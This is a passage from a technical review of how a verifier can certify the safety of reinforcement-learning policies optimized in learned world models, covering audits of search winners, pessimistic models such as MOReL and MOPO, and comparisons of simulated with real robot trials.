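3. Keep only the winner of each search, and record its predicted probability of harm.
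4. Run the winners in the real environment, or in a simulator that the verifier has separate reasons to trust.
5. Count the winners that do worse than predicted by more than the chosen amount.

If none of 300 winners fails, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such searches produce a failure. (One study that put a frozen world model through a stress test of this kind comes up later, with the real trials.)

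Checking random candidates is far less informative than checking winners, the candidates the model rates highest in each pool. Suppose the model badly over-predicts 0.1% of candidates and rates them above all others. A pool of 1,000 candidates then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one of them, and so of producing a bad winner. An audit of 300 random candidates would miss all of them 74% of the time. Showing that at most 1% of winners fail takes about 300 checks without a failure if the verifier audits winners, but about 300,000 if it audits random candidates, because it must then show that at most about one candidate in 100,000 is bad.

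In the warehouse, every search ends with a policy that always takes the fast aisle. At the true collision rate, 59 trips by these policies would have a 95% chance of including at least one collision. The behavior policy would need about 59,000 trips to take the fast aisle 59 times.

Random checks can also make a good model look bad, because some errors affect only candidates that the search never selects. Ma and Zhao trained two surrogates with the same method on the same kind of data. One over-predicted 24.7% of random candidates by more than the tolerance, and the other 25.2%. In searches over 1,000 candidates, those selected using the first surrogate never failed, while those selected using the second always did. A good record for one fitted model is therefore little evidence about another, even one built in the same way.

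Guarantees calibrated on random cases fail for the same reason. Ma and Zhao used conformal prediction to set a minimum value that at most 20% of random candidates should fall below. It worked for random candidates, but in the worst case 99% of winners fell below it. When they used the same number of evaluations, 120, to audit winners instead, at most 15% of later winners fell below the new minimum in each of the 16 configurations they tested.

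The researchers also asked which measurements predict how well a surrogate will perform in a search. They fitted 432 surrogates across three tasks, two on tuning the settings of a machine-learning method and one on choosing among 15,625 neural network designs. They knew the true result for every candidate. Half the surrogates learned from a random sample of candidates, and the rest learned only from the worse-performing half of the candidates. This second kind of training data resembles logs from a behavior policy that performs worse than the new one.

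Their audit repeatedly used a surrogate to choose the best candidate from a pool, then checked how often one new random candidate was clearly better. For this measurement and two others, the table shows the rank correlation with the quality lost by trusting the surrogate's choice, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. The ranges cover the three tasks and both kinds of training data.

| Measurement | Rank correlation with lost quality |
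|---|---|
| Audit of winners, many evaluations | 0.89–0.99 |
| Audit of winners, 120 rounds | 0.80–0.94 |
| Misordering of random pairs | 0.56–0.86 |
| Share of variation explained | 0.33–0.80 |

The correlations in the first row are high partly because an audit with many evaluations comes close to directly measuring performance in a search, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge. The result for 120 rounds is more relevant in practice.

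These experiments concern design search, where someone makes one choice and then measures its quality, not sequential control, where each action changes the states that follow. Ma and Zhao extend part of the theory to policies by treating each complete real run as one measurement. A verifier can then use real runs to certify the best policy on a fixed list, however the developer produced the list. Certifying a step that improves a policy is still an open problem, because an error there affects later decisions.

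The audit also takes more runs when the winners are policies, because the figure of 300 assumes that one evaluation shows how good a winner is. Bounding a single policy's probability of harm at 1% already takes about 300 safe runs, so doing this for 300 winners would take 90,000. A smaller audit runs each winner once and compares the total number of harmful runs with the model's prediction. If the model predicts a 1% probability of harm for each of 300 winners, about three runs should end in harm, and 12 would be strong evidence against the model. This tests how much the model overrates the winners on average, so it could miss a few very bad ones.

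The verifier must not count simulated runs as real measurements. Ma and Zhao give an example with two policies, where the model rates the worse one higher. If a procedure counts the model's runs as real, its statistical confidence will grow as it collects more of them, and it will certify the worse policy without any real runs.

If real harm is unacceptable, the verifier has to use a trusted simulator. With a simulator, the verifier can also search for errors directly by rewarding policies that cause harm in the simulator but look safe in the model. This can find errors faster than waiting for them to appear among the highest-scoring policies. But the number of errors it finds does not measure how often the developer's ordinary optimization would run into them.

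### Where optimizing in a learned model has worked

Optimizing a policy in a learned model can improve its real-world performance, despite the risk of exploitation. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with a robot arm in *World-Gymnast*. Their world model generates video of what the arm's actions will cause, and a separate AI model judges from the video whether the arm completed its task. They started with a policy trained on expert demonstrations, optimized it in the world model, and tested it on four real tasks. For comparison, they also optimized the same starting policy in a conventional physics simulator.

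| Task | Starting policy | Optimized in a conventional simulator | Optimized in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The figures are success rates on the real robot, from five sets of ten trials for each policy and task. Training in the world model beat training in the simulator on three tasks, although the simulator included copies of the test scenes and the world-model training did not include those tasks. Training in the simulator used a different reward, so the results are not entirely comparable. Training in the world model did not improve the success rate on closing the drawer.

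These results show that real performance improved, but not that the model predicted the success rates accurately, which a verifier needs to know. A policy can improve greatly in a model that overstates every success rate by 20 percentage points.

When Sharma and colleagues trained the policy further in the world model, using only the drawer-closing task and starting from the first image of the real scene, its success rate on that task rose to 100%, but its performance on other tasks generally fell. They warn that policies may exploit physics that the video model has hallucinated, and they call for rigorous safety checks before anyone uses such policies where safety is critical.

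Spieler and Behnke (2026) tested whether the planner in *Dream-MPC* exploits errors in its world model. The planner takes a few action sequences proposed by a learned policy, adjusts each one to raise its predicted return, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again. They compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot, a simulated two-part pendulum that has to swing upright, and found only small differences across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The version they tested had no penalty for uncertainty, so a penalty cannot explain the result. They suggest that the differences were small because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanning corrected some of the errors.

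They tested for exploitation on this task only, and the paper's other results are less reassuring. In some tasks, a longer planning horizon or more optimization steps made real performance worse, possibly because the model was inaccurate. In a task where a simulated dog has to run, one version of the value function, which estimates future reward, was trained without examples of good performance. It predicted nearly the same low value for every episode of a much stronger policy. A search for high scores would miss this error because the optimizer avoids behavior that the model underrates. Such an error can lead someone to reject a good policy without making a dangerous one look safe.

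The conditions differed from those of the Doom experiment in several ways.

| | Doom controller | Robot arm | Acrobot planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for the model | Games played by a random policy | Robot recordings from many policies and tasks | The planner's own episodes, added throughout training |
| Start of the search | Untrained controller | Policy trained on demonstrations | Actions proposed by a learned policy |
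| Length of simulated runs | Whole games, often over 2,000 steps | Up to 40 steps | 15 steps before replanning |
| Result | At low temperatures, high scores in the model and very low ones in the real game | Large real gains on two tasks, a smaller gain on one and none on another | Small gap between predicted and actual returns |

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time across the three systems, so the table does not show which one mattered most. Theory suggests each should help, because better coverage makes the errors smaller, a search that stays near a competent policy reaches fewer unfamiliar states, and short runs leave errors less time to build up. A verifier can check all three for the new policy. Someone who has only an old log can't get the Acrobot planner's main advantage, a model that keeps learning from the policy's own behavior.

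### What a failed search can show

One confirmed over-prediction proves that the model is wrong about that policy. A search that finds no over-predictions supports a conclusion only about future searches of the same kind. If the new policy came from the same procedure as the audited winners, the 1% limit also applies to it. But if the developer runs 50 searches and submits the policy with the lowest predicted harm, that policy comes from a pool 50 times as large. For the limit to apply, each audited search has to include that final choice too.

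The result also depends on the model and the search staying the same. Retraining the model voids the audit, since the new model has new errors. Even a small change in the candidates can matter. Ma and Zhao prove that if the probability of drawing any given kind of candidate changes by at most β, the failure rate among winners from pools of N candidates can rise by up to N × β. With pools of 1,000, a shift of 0.01% could therefore add ten percentage points. Their experiments suggest that the real effect is often much smaller. With pools of 100, N × β exceeds 100% at a shift of 3%, so the formula no longer rules out any failure rate, but the measured failure rates stayed within the audit's limit until the shift reached about 20%. Repeating the audit after such a shift restored a valid limit in all 48 cases tested.

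A search may also find nothing because it was too weak. The optimizer may have stopped at the first decent policy it found, or the reward may have steered it away from the hazard. The verifier can test the search by planting errors in a copy of the model and counting how many the optimizer finds. For example, the verifier could set the collision rate in one dangerous aisle to zero. If the optimizer finds only half of the planted errors, its failure to find real ones is weak evidence that the model has none. Even finding all of them would show only that the search can find errors similar to the planted ones.

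The search also cannot find an error that the comparison does not reveal. If the world model and the trusted simulator both leave out people in the aisle, every candidate the optimizer selects will pass. Real trials do not have this weakness, but it takes many of them to catch a rare harm.

When the search finds an error, the verifier can correct the model there and search again. In simulated design problems where Ma and Zhao had planted over-predictions, correcting the highest-rated candidates first made the surrogate acceptable again after 50 to 530 corrections, while correcting random candidates had not done so after 6,400. After any correction, the verifier needs a new set of searches, because the corrected model will do well on the policies that exposed its errors.

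If there is only one finished policy, running it in the real environment is often simpler than auditing the search that produced it. The audit is more useful when a developer will produce many policies with the same model and procedure, or when the new policy is too dangerous to run and a trusted simulator is available.

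## Building pessimism into the model

Pessimism protects against errors in the world model that a search has not found and corrected. Wherever no one has shown that the model is accurate, the verifier replaces its prediction with a deliberately unfavorable one. If the new policy is still safe in the altered model, its safety doesn't depend on the unchecked predictions.

### A failure state for everything unknown

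The simplest sound construction adds a *failure state* to the model. The model keeps its fitted predictions inside the known region, where its one-step error has been shown to be at most ε. Every state-action pair outside that region leads to the failure state with certainty. A run that enters the failure state stays there, and the verifier counts the run as harm.

Let p̂ be the probability that the new policy causes harm or reaches the failure state within H steps in this pessimistic model. Then

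real probability of harm or of leaving the known region ≤ p̂ + H × ε.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Imagine altering the real environment in the same way, so that every pair outside the known region leads to the failure state. Runs that stay inside the region do not change, and runs that leave it now end in failure. The probability of harm or failure in this altered environment therefore equals the real probability of harm or of leaving the region.
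2. Compare the altered environment with the pessimistic model. Inside the known region, the one-step error is at most ε. Outside it the error is zero, because both lead to the failure state.
3. Apply the earlier bound, by which two harm probabilities differ by at most H times the average one-step error. That average is at most ε.

The probability of harm alone cannot be higher, so the limit covers it too. The proof does not use the fitted predictions outside the known region, so the result holds even if they are completely wrong. It also holds for a policy that an optimizer chose inside the pessimistic model, provided the limit ε holds for all known pairs at once.

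In the warehouse with 50 aisles, the new policy makes one trip in a thousand through an uncovered aisle. Over 20 trips, its chance of reaching the failure state in the pessimistic model is 2.0%. The error limits in the other aisles add about 1.6 points, so the bound is about 3.5%, almost the same as the bound from the coverage map. But an optimizer using the pessimistic model would move those trips to a well-covered aisle, which lowers the bound to about 1.6%.

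Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, introduced this construction for learning policies from logs. They call the extra state HALT and give it a large negative reward. If R is the largest possible reward in size, γ the discount factor, α the error limit in the known region and d₀ the error in the model's starting-state probabilities, they prove for every policy that

value in the pessimistic model ≤ real value + 2R/(1 − γ) × d₀ + 2γR/(1 − γ)² × α.

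Like the bound on harm, this contains no term for the unknown region. But the pessimistic model can greatly underrate a policy, by up to an extra 2R/(1 − γ) times the average of γᵗ, where t is the step at which the policy first enters the unknown region. With γ = 0.99, leaving the known region at step 200 adds at most 13% as much error as leaving it immediately. Kidambi and colleagues also show that in the worst case, no method that learns only from the logs can reduce the loss from missing coverage by more than a logarithmic factor. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a performance guarantee for a variant that also learns the reward function, which the original takes as given.

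The extra state must be at least as bad as anything that could really happen. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction but gives the extra state a reward of zero, and its analysis accounts for the difference through the range of possible values. In a task where every real reward is negative, however, a stopping state worth zero would be the best state to reach. For a safety claim, the verifier should count reaching the extra state as harm.

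### The fast aisle under pessimism

The original warehouse log contains ten fast trips, all of them safe. The verifier could declare the fast aisle unknown and count every fast trip as a failure. A milder option is to replace the model's collision rate of zero with 25.9%, the 95% upper confidence limit after ten safe trips. For the slow aisle, with 9,990 safe trips, the same limit is 0.03%. The table shows the probability of at least one collision in 20 trips.

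| Policy | Fitted model | Pessimistic model | Real warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0% | 99.75% | 64% |
| Always slow | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |

Suppose the specification allows a collision probability of 1% over 20 trips. Both policies pass in the fitted model, and an optimizer chooses the fast one, but only the slow policy passes in the pessimistic model. (For 95% confidence in both limits together, the limits rise to 30.8% and 0.04%, and still only the slow policy passes.) A mixed policy could send at most about 0.08% of its trips down the fast aisle and still pass. That is slightly less than the 0.1% in the log.

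The verifier is right to reject the fast policy here, but it would also reject it if the aisle were perfectly safe, because the log would look the same. Pessimism prevents harm if the aisle is dangerous, but it gives up the benefit of the fast policy if the aisle is safe. Only data from more fast trips can show which is true.

### Penalties instead of a failure state

A fixed boundary treats a pair just outside the known region as certain failure. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, instead subtract a penalty from the reward at each step, which grows with the estimated error of the model. Their derivation starts from the version of the simulation identity that follows the policy through the model:

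real value = average total over modeled runs of [r(s, a) − γ G(s, a)],

where the total discounts later steps. G(s, a) is the average real value of the next states that the model predicts, minus the average real value of the next states that actually follow. Nobody can compute G, because it depends on real values. Suppose, however, that u(s, a) is at least as large as the model's one-step error at every pair. For rewards between 0 and 1, G is then at most u/(1 − γ), and subtracting λu from the reward at each step, with λ = γ/(1 − γ), gives a true lower bound on the policy's real value.

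With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 1% at one step reduces the reward by 0.99, almost all that is available at that step. For harm within H steps, the verifier can add u to the modeled probability at each step. A pair with an error of 2% then adds two percentage points each time the policy visits it. If the verifier instead used a failure state with an error limit of 1%, the same pair would count as certain failure. Yu and colleagues note that their softer penalty allows a policy to take a few risky actions and return to familiar states.

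The bound holds only if u is large enough. For the fast aisle, u must be at least 0.05 per trip, which adds up to 100% over 20 trips. Disagreement within an ensemble can be zero there, and using it as u would then give a bound of 0%. Yu and colleagues call a sufficiently large u an admissible error estimator, and say that their implementation uses heuristics instead.

Two later methods avoid estimating the error at each pair. *COMBO* (2021) argues that uncertainty estimates from deep neural networks can be unreliable. *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that COMBO instead trains the value function to give lower estimates for state-action pairs outside the data distribution and higher estimates for pairs within it. This makes the values conservative but leaves the transition model unchanged, so a verifier still has no pessimistic model in which to run a proof. COMBO also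 leaves open how to set the strength of the penalty from logs alone.

*RAMBO-RL* (2022) makes the transition model adversarial. The policy learns to raise its predicted value while the model learns to lower it, and a second part of the model's training keeps its predictions close to the logged outcomes. In the warehouse, the model would raise the predicted collision rate in the fast aisle until any further increase would fit the ten safe trips too poorly. The more weight the developer gives to matching the logs, the less the rate rises, and with too much weight it stays close to zero.

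### The worst case over plausible models

A more principled way to limit the adversary is to let it choose only models that are consistent with the logs. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, start with a class of candidate models and keep each one whose predictions on the logged pairs are close to the best-fitting model's. They rate each policy by its lowest value in any remaining model, then choose the policy with the highest rating.

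Their guarantee requires *partial coverage*, meaning that the logs cover some good policy, called the comparison policy, but not necessarily every policy. If the true model is on the list, then

real value of the chosen policy
≥ worst-case value of the chosen policy
≥ worst-case value of the comparison policy
≥ real value of the comparison policy − largest error of any listed model about the comparison policy.

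The first inequality holds because the true model is one of the models considered, and the second holds because the chosen policy has the highest worst-case value. The third follows from the definition of error. Since every model considered fits the logs well, the simulation lemma and the comparison policy's coverage coefficient limit this error. Ross and Bagnell's bound for ordinary optimization also needed a coverage coefficient for the optimized policy. Pessimism removes the need for that second coefficient, so the chosen policy is nearly as good as any policy that the logs cover well.

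For structured environments, such as those where each variable depends on only a few others, Uehara and Sun replace the coefficient with smaller quantities.

A verifier mainly needs the first inequality, which holds for any policy. For harm, it means that the highest harm probability under any listed model is a valid upper limit, provided the class contains the true model. That condition is demanding, and the log can't confirm it. If all the models share a wrong assumption, taking the worst case over them doesn't correct it. Suppose every candidate assumes a single collision rate for both aisles. After 10,000 trips without a collision, the plausible rates go up to only 0.03%, so the worst-case collision probability over 20 fast trips is 0.6%, while the real probability is 64%.

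Searching a large class of models for the worst one can also be computationally hard. Uehara and Sun therefore propose a Bayesian alternative that repeatedly draws a model at random, with probability set by its plausibility given the logs, and improves the policy slightly in that model. This method needs no explicit penalty, but its guarantee holds only on average over the models the developer considered plausible beforehand.

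Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use plausibility differently. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. If all the theories fit the data equally well, the only safe limit on harm is the highest prediction of any member. When some theories fit better than others, they select the "cautious" theory that maximizes

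(probability of the theory given the data) × (probability of harm according to the theory),

and use its harm prediction as the limit. They intend the limit for a guardrail that rejects dangerous actions during operation. They prove that if the true theory starts with a nonzero probability and the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, then after enough observations the cautious theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

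We don't know how many observations are enough. Suppose three theories put the fast aisle's collision rate at 0%, 5% and 20%, and are equally likely at first. After ten safe trips, their probabilities are about 59%, 35% and 6%. Multiplying each probability by the predicted collision rate gives 0, 0.018 and 0.013. The 5% theory has the largest product, so it is the cautious theory and sets the limit. That limit is right for our warehouse, but it would be four times too low if the true rate were 20%, which ten safe trips do not rule out.

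The proof for independent data also assumes that all the theories give different probability distributions over the observations. Two theories that differ only about an aisle no cart has used violate this assumption. Bengio and colleagues also give a limit for data that are not independent. It too holds only with a certain probability, and raising that probability generally makes the limit looser.

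### Better policies and valid bounds

In training, a pessimism penalty succeeds if it leads to a policy that performs well in reality, but a pessimistic estimate used in a certificate has to be a real bound on harm. The table shows what each method needs to provide such a bound.

| Method | What it makes pessimistic | What a valid bound requires |
|---|---|---|
| MOReL | Transitions outside the known region | A proven error limit for every known pair |
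| MOPO | The reward at each step | An error estimate that is never too low |
| COMBO | The learned values | A penalty large enough to outweigh the errors |
| RAMBO | The transition model | A true model within the adversary's reach, and an adversary that finds the worst case |
| Uehara and Sun | The choice among plausible models | The true model on the list, and an exact search for the worst case |
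| Bengio and colleagues | The choice among theories | A nonzero starting probability for the true theory, and enough data |

In theory, MOReL treats a state-action pair as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks and called a pair known if the largest difference between any two predictions was below a threshold that they tuned. This test doesn't guarantee the error bound, because the disagreement between networks can be far smaller than the model's error.

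The pessimistic model still worked well for training. The experiments used four simulated robots that learn to walk, run or hop, each with several logs equivalent to a million steps. On one type of log, policies trained without pessimism often got worse after a few hundred updates for three of the four robots, while MOReL's improved steadily. The policies' values in the pessimistic model stayed close to their real values and never exceeded them by much. The result depended heavily on the logs. For the hopping robot, the final policy scored 3,642 with logs from a partly trained policy and 2,354 with logs from an untrained one. For a four-legged robot, the scores were 3,663 and 1,001.

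These experiments show that the threshold suited these robots and logs. Anyone verifying a different system would need separate evidence that the pairs below the threshold have small errors, and the same applies to every heuristic penalty.

### The edge-of-reach problem

Penalties for model error can also improve training for a reason unrelated to model error. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics of the simulated robots. The model then had no errors, so every penalty based on model uncertainty became zero. Performance collapsed on most data sets, though it should have been at least as good as before if model errors had been the only problem.

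The cause is how these methods learn values. They use short rollouts from logged states and estimate the value of each state from the estimated value of the next one. Sims and colleagues use the term *edge-of-reach* for states that can occur only at the last step of such a rollout, whatever the policy does. These methods use the values of edge-of-reach states to update the values of earlier states, but never update the edge-of-reach values because no rollout continues from those states. If one of these values is too high, nothing corrects it, the policy learns to head for that state, and the error spreads to the values of other states.

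The table shows part of the results on D4RL, a standard collection of logs. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. "Medium" logs come from a moderately good policy, and "medium-expert" logs also include expert data. RAVL, the method Sims and colleagues propose, trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate, which makes the values pessimistic where the estimates disagree.

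| Robot and log | Penalty method, learned model | Penalty method, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Two further checks support their explanation. In a small test environment, they supplied correct values only for edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, and the failure disappeared. On the robot tasks, they found that the rewards predicted by the learned model stayed below 10. Those rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain the exploding values.

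With learned models, RAVL averages about 77 over the 12 data sets, although it has no penalty for model error. The best penalty method averages 80, while MOPO averages 70, RAMBO 68 and COMBO 67. A high score on this benchmark is therefore little evidence that a penalty measures model error. Sims and colleagues note that the models for these tasks are very accurate, so other tasks may well need both kinds of protection.

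A verifier can avoid the edge-of-reach problem by simulating the finished policy for the whole horizon and counting harmful runs, which requires no learned values. Model errors accumulate over more steps in longer simulations, but the H × ε term already accounts for that. A certificate that uses short simulations and a learned estimate of the remaining risk is fully exposed to the problem, even if its world model is perfect.

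### How much performance pessimism costs

A penalty that keeps a policy away from unfamiliar states where the model is accurate wastes part of what the model has learned. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024) show this in *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* with an agent that moves around a square. The logs covered only a band through the middle, and the highest rewards lay in a corner. A policy trained with MOPO never reached that corner. Their method, ORPO, generates simulated experience with a second policy that earns a bonus for uncertainty, then trains the final policy on that experience with the usual penalty applied. The final policy reached the corner and still avoided areas with low rewards.

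On D4RL, ORPO reportedly outperformed the baseline that used only penalties by 30%, but the gain was uneven. On the medium Hopper log, ORPO scored 30.4 with a standard deviation of 37.4, compared with a listed score of 95.4 for MOReL. The final policy still learns from penalized rewards, so the results are stronger evidence for wider simulation than against pessimism.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, go further and remove the uncertainty penalty. Their method, PSPO, trains ten models, gives each a weight, and generates simulated experience from models drawn at random according to these weights. Over 18 D4RL data sets it averages 91.2, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, the strongest pessimistic method they tested, 68.0 for RAMBO and 65.1 for MOReL. The lead over PMDB is small and varies by data set. PSPO scored 97.0 to PMDB's 79.9 on one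 Walker2d log, but 93.3 to PMDB's 105.7 on the expert HalfCheetah log. Lin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 for the difference, but their test statistic gives that value only for a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.06.

PSPO also penalizes the learned policy for departing from the behavior policy. When Lin and colleagues removed this penalty, scores fell by 5% to 79%, depending on the data set. Their results therefore suggest that a developer can replace a penalty on uncertain states with one on unusual actions, but they do not show that training works without any restraint.

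PSPO has two drawbacks as the basis for a certificate. Its models consistently predicted higher returns than the real ones, so a verifier who relied on those predictions would overrate the policy. Lin and colleagues present this overestimation as proof that the method isn't pessimistic. The second drawback is that PSPO weights each model by how well it agrees with the current value function, not by how likely it is to be true, and the weighting doesn't compare the model's predictions with logged outcomes. At the setting the researchers recommend, the weights were equivalent to using between 1.3 and 7.5 of the ten models, and fewer than two in most of the HalfCheetah measurements.

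Developers can still train a policy with PSPO and then check it in a pessimistic model, because the known-region proof holds for any policy. But a policy trained without an incentive to stay in the known region may leave it often, which would make the bound too high to be useful. Developers who want a certificate may therefore have to accept some loss of performance in training.

### Limiting how far each update can move

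Another way to stay near the data is to restrict the policy directly, as Delgrange and colleagues do with their small policy updates. The rule behind their method, Deep SPI (for "safe policy improvement"), keeps each action's probability between 2 − C and C times its old value, for a fixed C between 1 and 2. An update also can't introduce an action that the old policy never took. For finite environments, they prove that the best update within these limits never makes the policy worse, and that repeating such updates leads to the best possible policy. Both results assume that the updates are computed from the policy's real values.

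Relying on the world model takes a stricter limit. Let D be the largest factor by which an update multiplies any action's probability. Their bound is

|real return − modeled return| ≤ L × (E_R/γ + K × E_T) / (1/D − γ).

L is the average length of a run under the old policy. E_R and E_T are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states on the old policy's data. K reflects how sharply values can change between similar states. The bound holds only if γ is above 1/2, D is below 1/γ, and small differences between modeled states do not grow too quickly from step to step.

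D is limited because, after t steps, the new policy may be up to Dᵗ times as likely as the old one to have made a given series of choices, while discounting multiplies the weight of that step by γᵗ. The sum of (D × γ)ᵗ over all steps is finite only if D × γ is below 1.

The limit on D is very tight for long horizons. With γ = 0.99, D must be below about 1.0101, so no action can become more than about 1% more likely in a single update. The factor 1/(1/D − γ) is 100 for an unchanged policy, 199 for D = 1.005 and 926 for D = 1.009. Moving the cart entirely to the fast aisle within this limit would take almost 700 updates instead of about ten.

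Delgrange and colleagues first tested Deep SPI in a small maze with two corridors, where moving up at the end brings a large reward in one and a large loss in the other. PPO, a standard learning algorithm that also limits the size of updates but has no world model, represented the two ends as the same state. It always moved right and earned about 4.8. Deep SPI learned to tell the two ends apart and earned about 8. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, Deep SPI's overall scores matched or exceeded those of PPO and of a PPO variant that learns a world model without the same restriction on updates. Deep SPI also predicted the next state more accurately than that variant.

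In those tests the policy learned from real experience, and the world model served mainly to improve the representation of states. In a variant, DreamSPI, the policy learns from simulated experience instead. DreamSPI made progress in several games, but its median score was below both baselines. This variant is closer to the problem of trusting a learned model, and it did worse even though the model kept receiving new data from the current policy.

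Someone with only an old log could still use the bound to justify one small step away from the behavior policy, and an appendix to the paper gives a version that allows for sampling error. But a finished policy that always takes an action the log almost never contains is much more than a small step away.

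## Comparing the model's predictions with real trials

Real trials can show whether a policy that a pessimistic model rejects is actually safe. They also let a verifier test the world model directly, by running the same policies in the model and in reality and comparing the outcomes. Robotics researchers now do this routinely because they hope learned simulators can replace slow tests on physical robots.

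### Matched runs in the model and in reality

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, describe a protocol with four steps:

1. Run several versions of a policy on the real robot. Record the first images, the instruction, the video and whether the task succeeded.
2. Train the world model on other runs, keeping the test runs and their object layouts out of the training data.
3. Start the model from the first images of each test run. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next images, and the policy responds to those images until the task ends.
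4. Compare the outcomes in the model with those on the robot.

Simulated runs and real trials should start from the same images, because otherwise one set might begin from easier positions. The policy must also respond to the model's predictions. If the model only replays recorded actions, the test misses the errors that arise when a slightly wrong predicted image leads the policy to choose a different action.

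In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to a video model of a robot arm. They ran two policies on each of three tasks, with 120 trials of each policy-task pair on the robot and 120 in the model. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight policies from the same 300 starting states. They used LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator, as their reference, so their results measure how well one simulator predicts another. They also tested a publicly released video model further trained on LIBERO data.

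| World model | Reference | Correlation of success rates | Rank correlation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR+ | Real robot | 0.97 | 0.94 | not reported |
| PrimeSim | LIBERO simulator | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.8 points |
| Released video model | LIBERO simulator | 0.91 | 0.90 | 8.3 points |

The only comparison with a real robot uses six data points. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.74 to 0.997. This interval assumes the points are independent, but each task supplies two of them. If one task is much harder than another, a model that recognizes hard tasks will also get a high correlation, even if it can't tell the two policies apart within any task. Calculating the agreement separately for each task would better test whether the model can compare policies.

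The PrimeSim test has more data, and its average gap is about as small as a test of this size can detect. Two independent batches of 300 runs of the same policy would typically differ by about three points by chance, although shared starting states reduce this somewhat. The order of the best policies is also uncertain, despite the rank correlation of 1.00. The top three succeeded in 79%, 82% and 85% of runs in the reference simulator, and their order could easily change if the test were repeated.

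### Accuracy, ranking and saved trials

A world model can be useful by predicting each policy's rate of harm accurately, ranking the policies correctly, or reducing the number of real trials needed to reach a conclusion. A model that does one of these does not necessarily do the others.

Suppose three policies cause harm in 2%, 4% and 6% of real runs, and the model predicts 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%. The correlation and the rank correlation are both perfect, but if the specification allows harm in up to 1% of runs, two policies that should fail would pass based on the model's predictions. To check a policy against a safety threshold, the verifier must at least know how far the model may understate harm. Correct ranking is enough for choosing among policies if other evidence shows that the chosen one is safe.

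In the PrimeSim study, the released video model underestimated the success of the three best policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. Davies and colleagues point out that this makes it a poor tool for choosing among good policies. For a safety claim, this kind of error would be tolerable, because underestimating success is cautious. An overestimate of the same size would be dangerous, and a correlation does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates.

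These studies also measured success at ordinary tasks, with rates mostly between 30% and 85%. An average gap of 2.8 percentage points is small on that scale, but if the specification permits harm in 1% of runs, the gap is nearly three times the permitted rate.

A model can also predict a policy's success rate correctly but be wrong about how the policy fails. Zhou and colleagues trained several policies to pack a phone into a box, a task with four stages and about 700 control steps. Two of the policies each succeeded in 10 of 20 real runs. One failed nine times while placing the phone and once while closing the lid. The other failed twice while positioning the base, five times while placing the phone and three times while turning the lid. A model that predicted 50% for both could still get these failures wrong, which matters because a phone left on the table is a different harm from a phone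 crushed under the lid. The comparison should therefore count each kind of failure in the specification separately.

A model that matches real trials at one run length may not match them on longer runs. When the phone-packing model generated the task from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated how many runs would complete the later stages, and in replays some objects drifted or disappeared. When the researchers restarted the model from recorded images at each stage and multiplied the stage success rates, the result matched the real runs more closely. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the new policy enters each stage in much the same states as the recorded runs.

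### Who decides whether a simulated run succeeded

A person can see whether a real robot succeeded at its task. A video model produces only video, so researchers usually train a second model to classify the video as a success or failure, and that model's errors affect the predicted success rate.

In the PrimeSim test, a classifier examined each generated frame, and a run counted as a success if any frame passed. Under that rule, the longer a failed run is, the more likely it is to be counted as a success. If the classifier wrongly passed one frame in a thousand, independently each time, then 18% of failed runs with 200 frames would count as successes. Davies and colleagues still found close agreement, so their classifier can't have been that inaccurate on those tasks, but a verifier would need to check it again for each new policy.

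Ma and colleagues studied the judging problem using 324,000 short video segments from models that more than 100 teams had submitted to a public challenge. Each complete run was a chain of 20 to 30 segments, so there were roughly 11,000 to 16,000 runs. People scored each run from 0 to 3. A score of 2 or 3 meant that the model had predicted the real outcome correctly, and the difference between a 2 and a 3 was the quality of the video.

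Several common measures of video quality were misleading. Background consistency had a correlation of −0.45 with the human scores, because a video where nothing moves has a perfectly stable background. A general-purpose AI model that rated the realism of physical contact had a correlation of −0.11. The best automatic measure, which tracks whether objects keep their appearance, had a correlation of 0.88.

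They then trained an AI judge to imitate the human scores. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave the same score as people 87.8% of the time and was within one level 99.2% of the time, which they call near-perfect agreement. However, the step from 1 to 2 separates a wrong outcome from a right one, so a judge within one level can still misjudge the outcome, which is what matters here. Based on these figures, that could happen in up to one video in eight.

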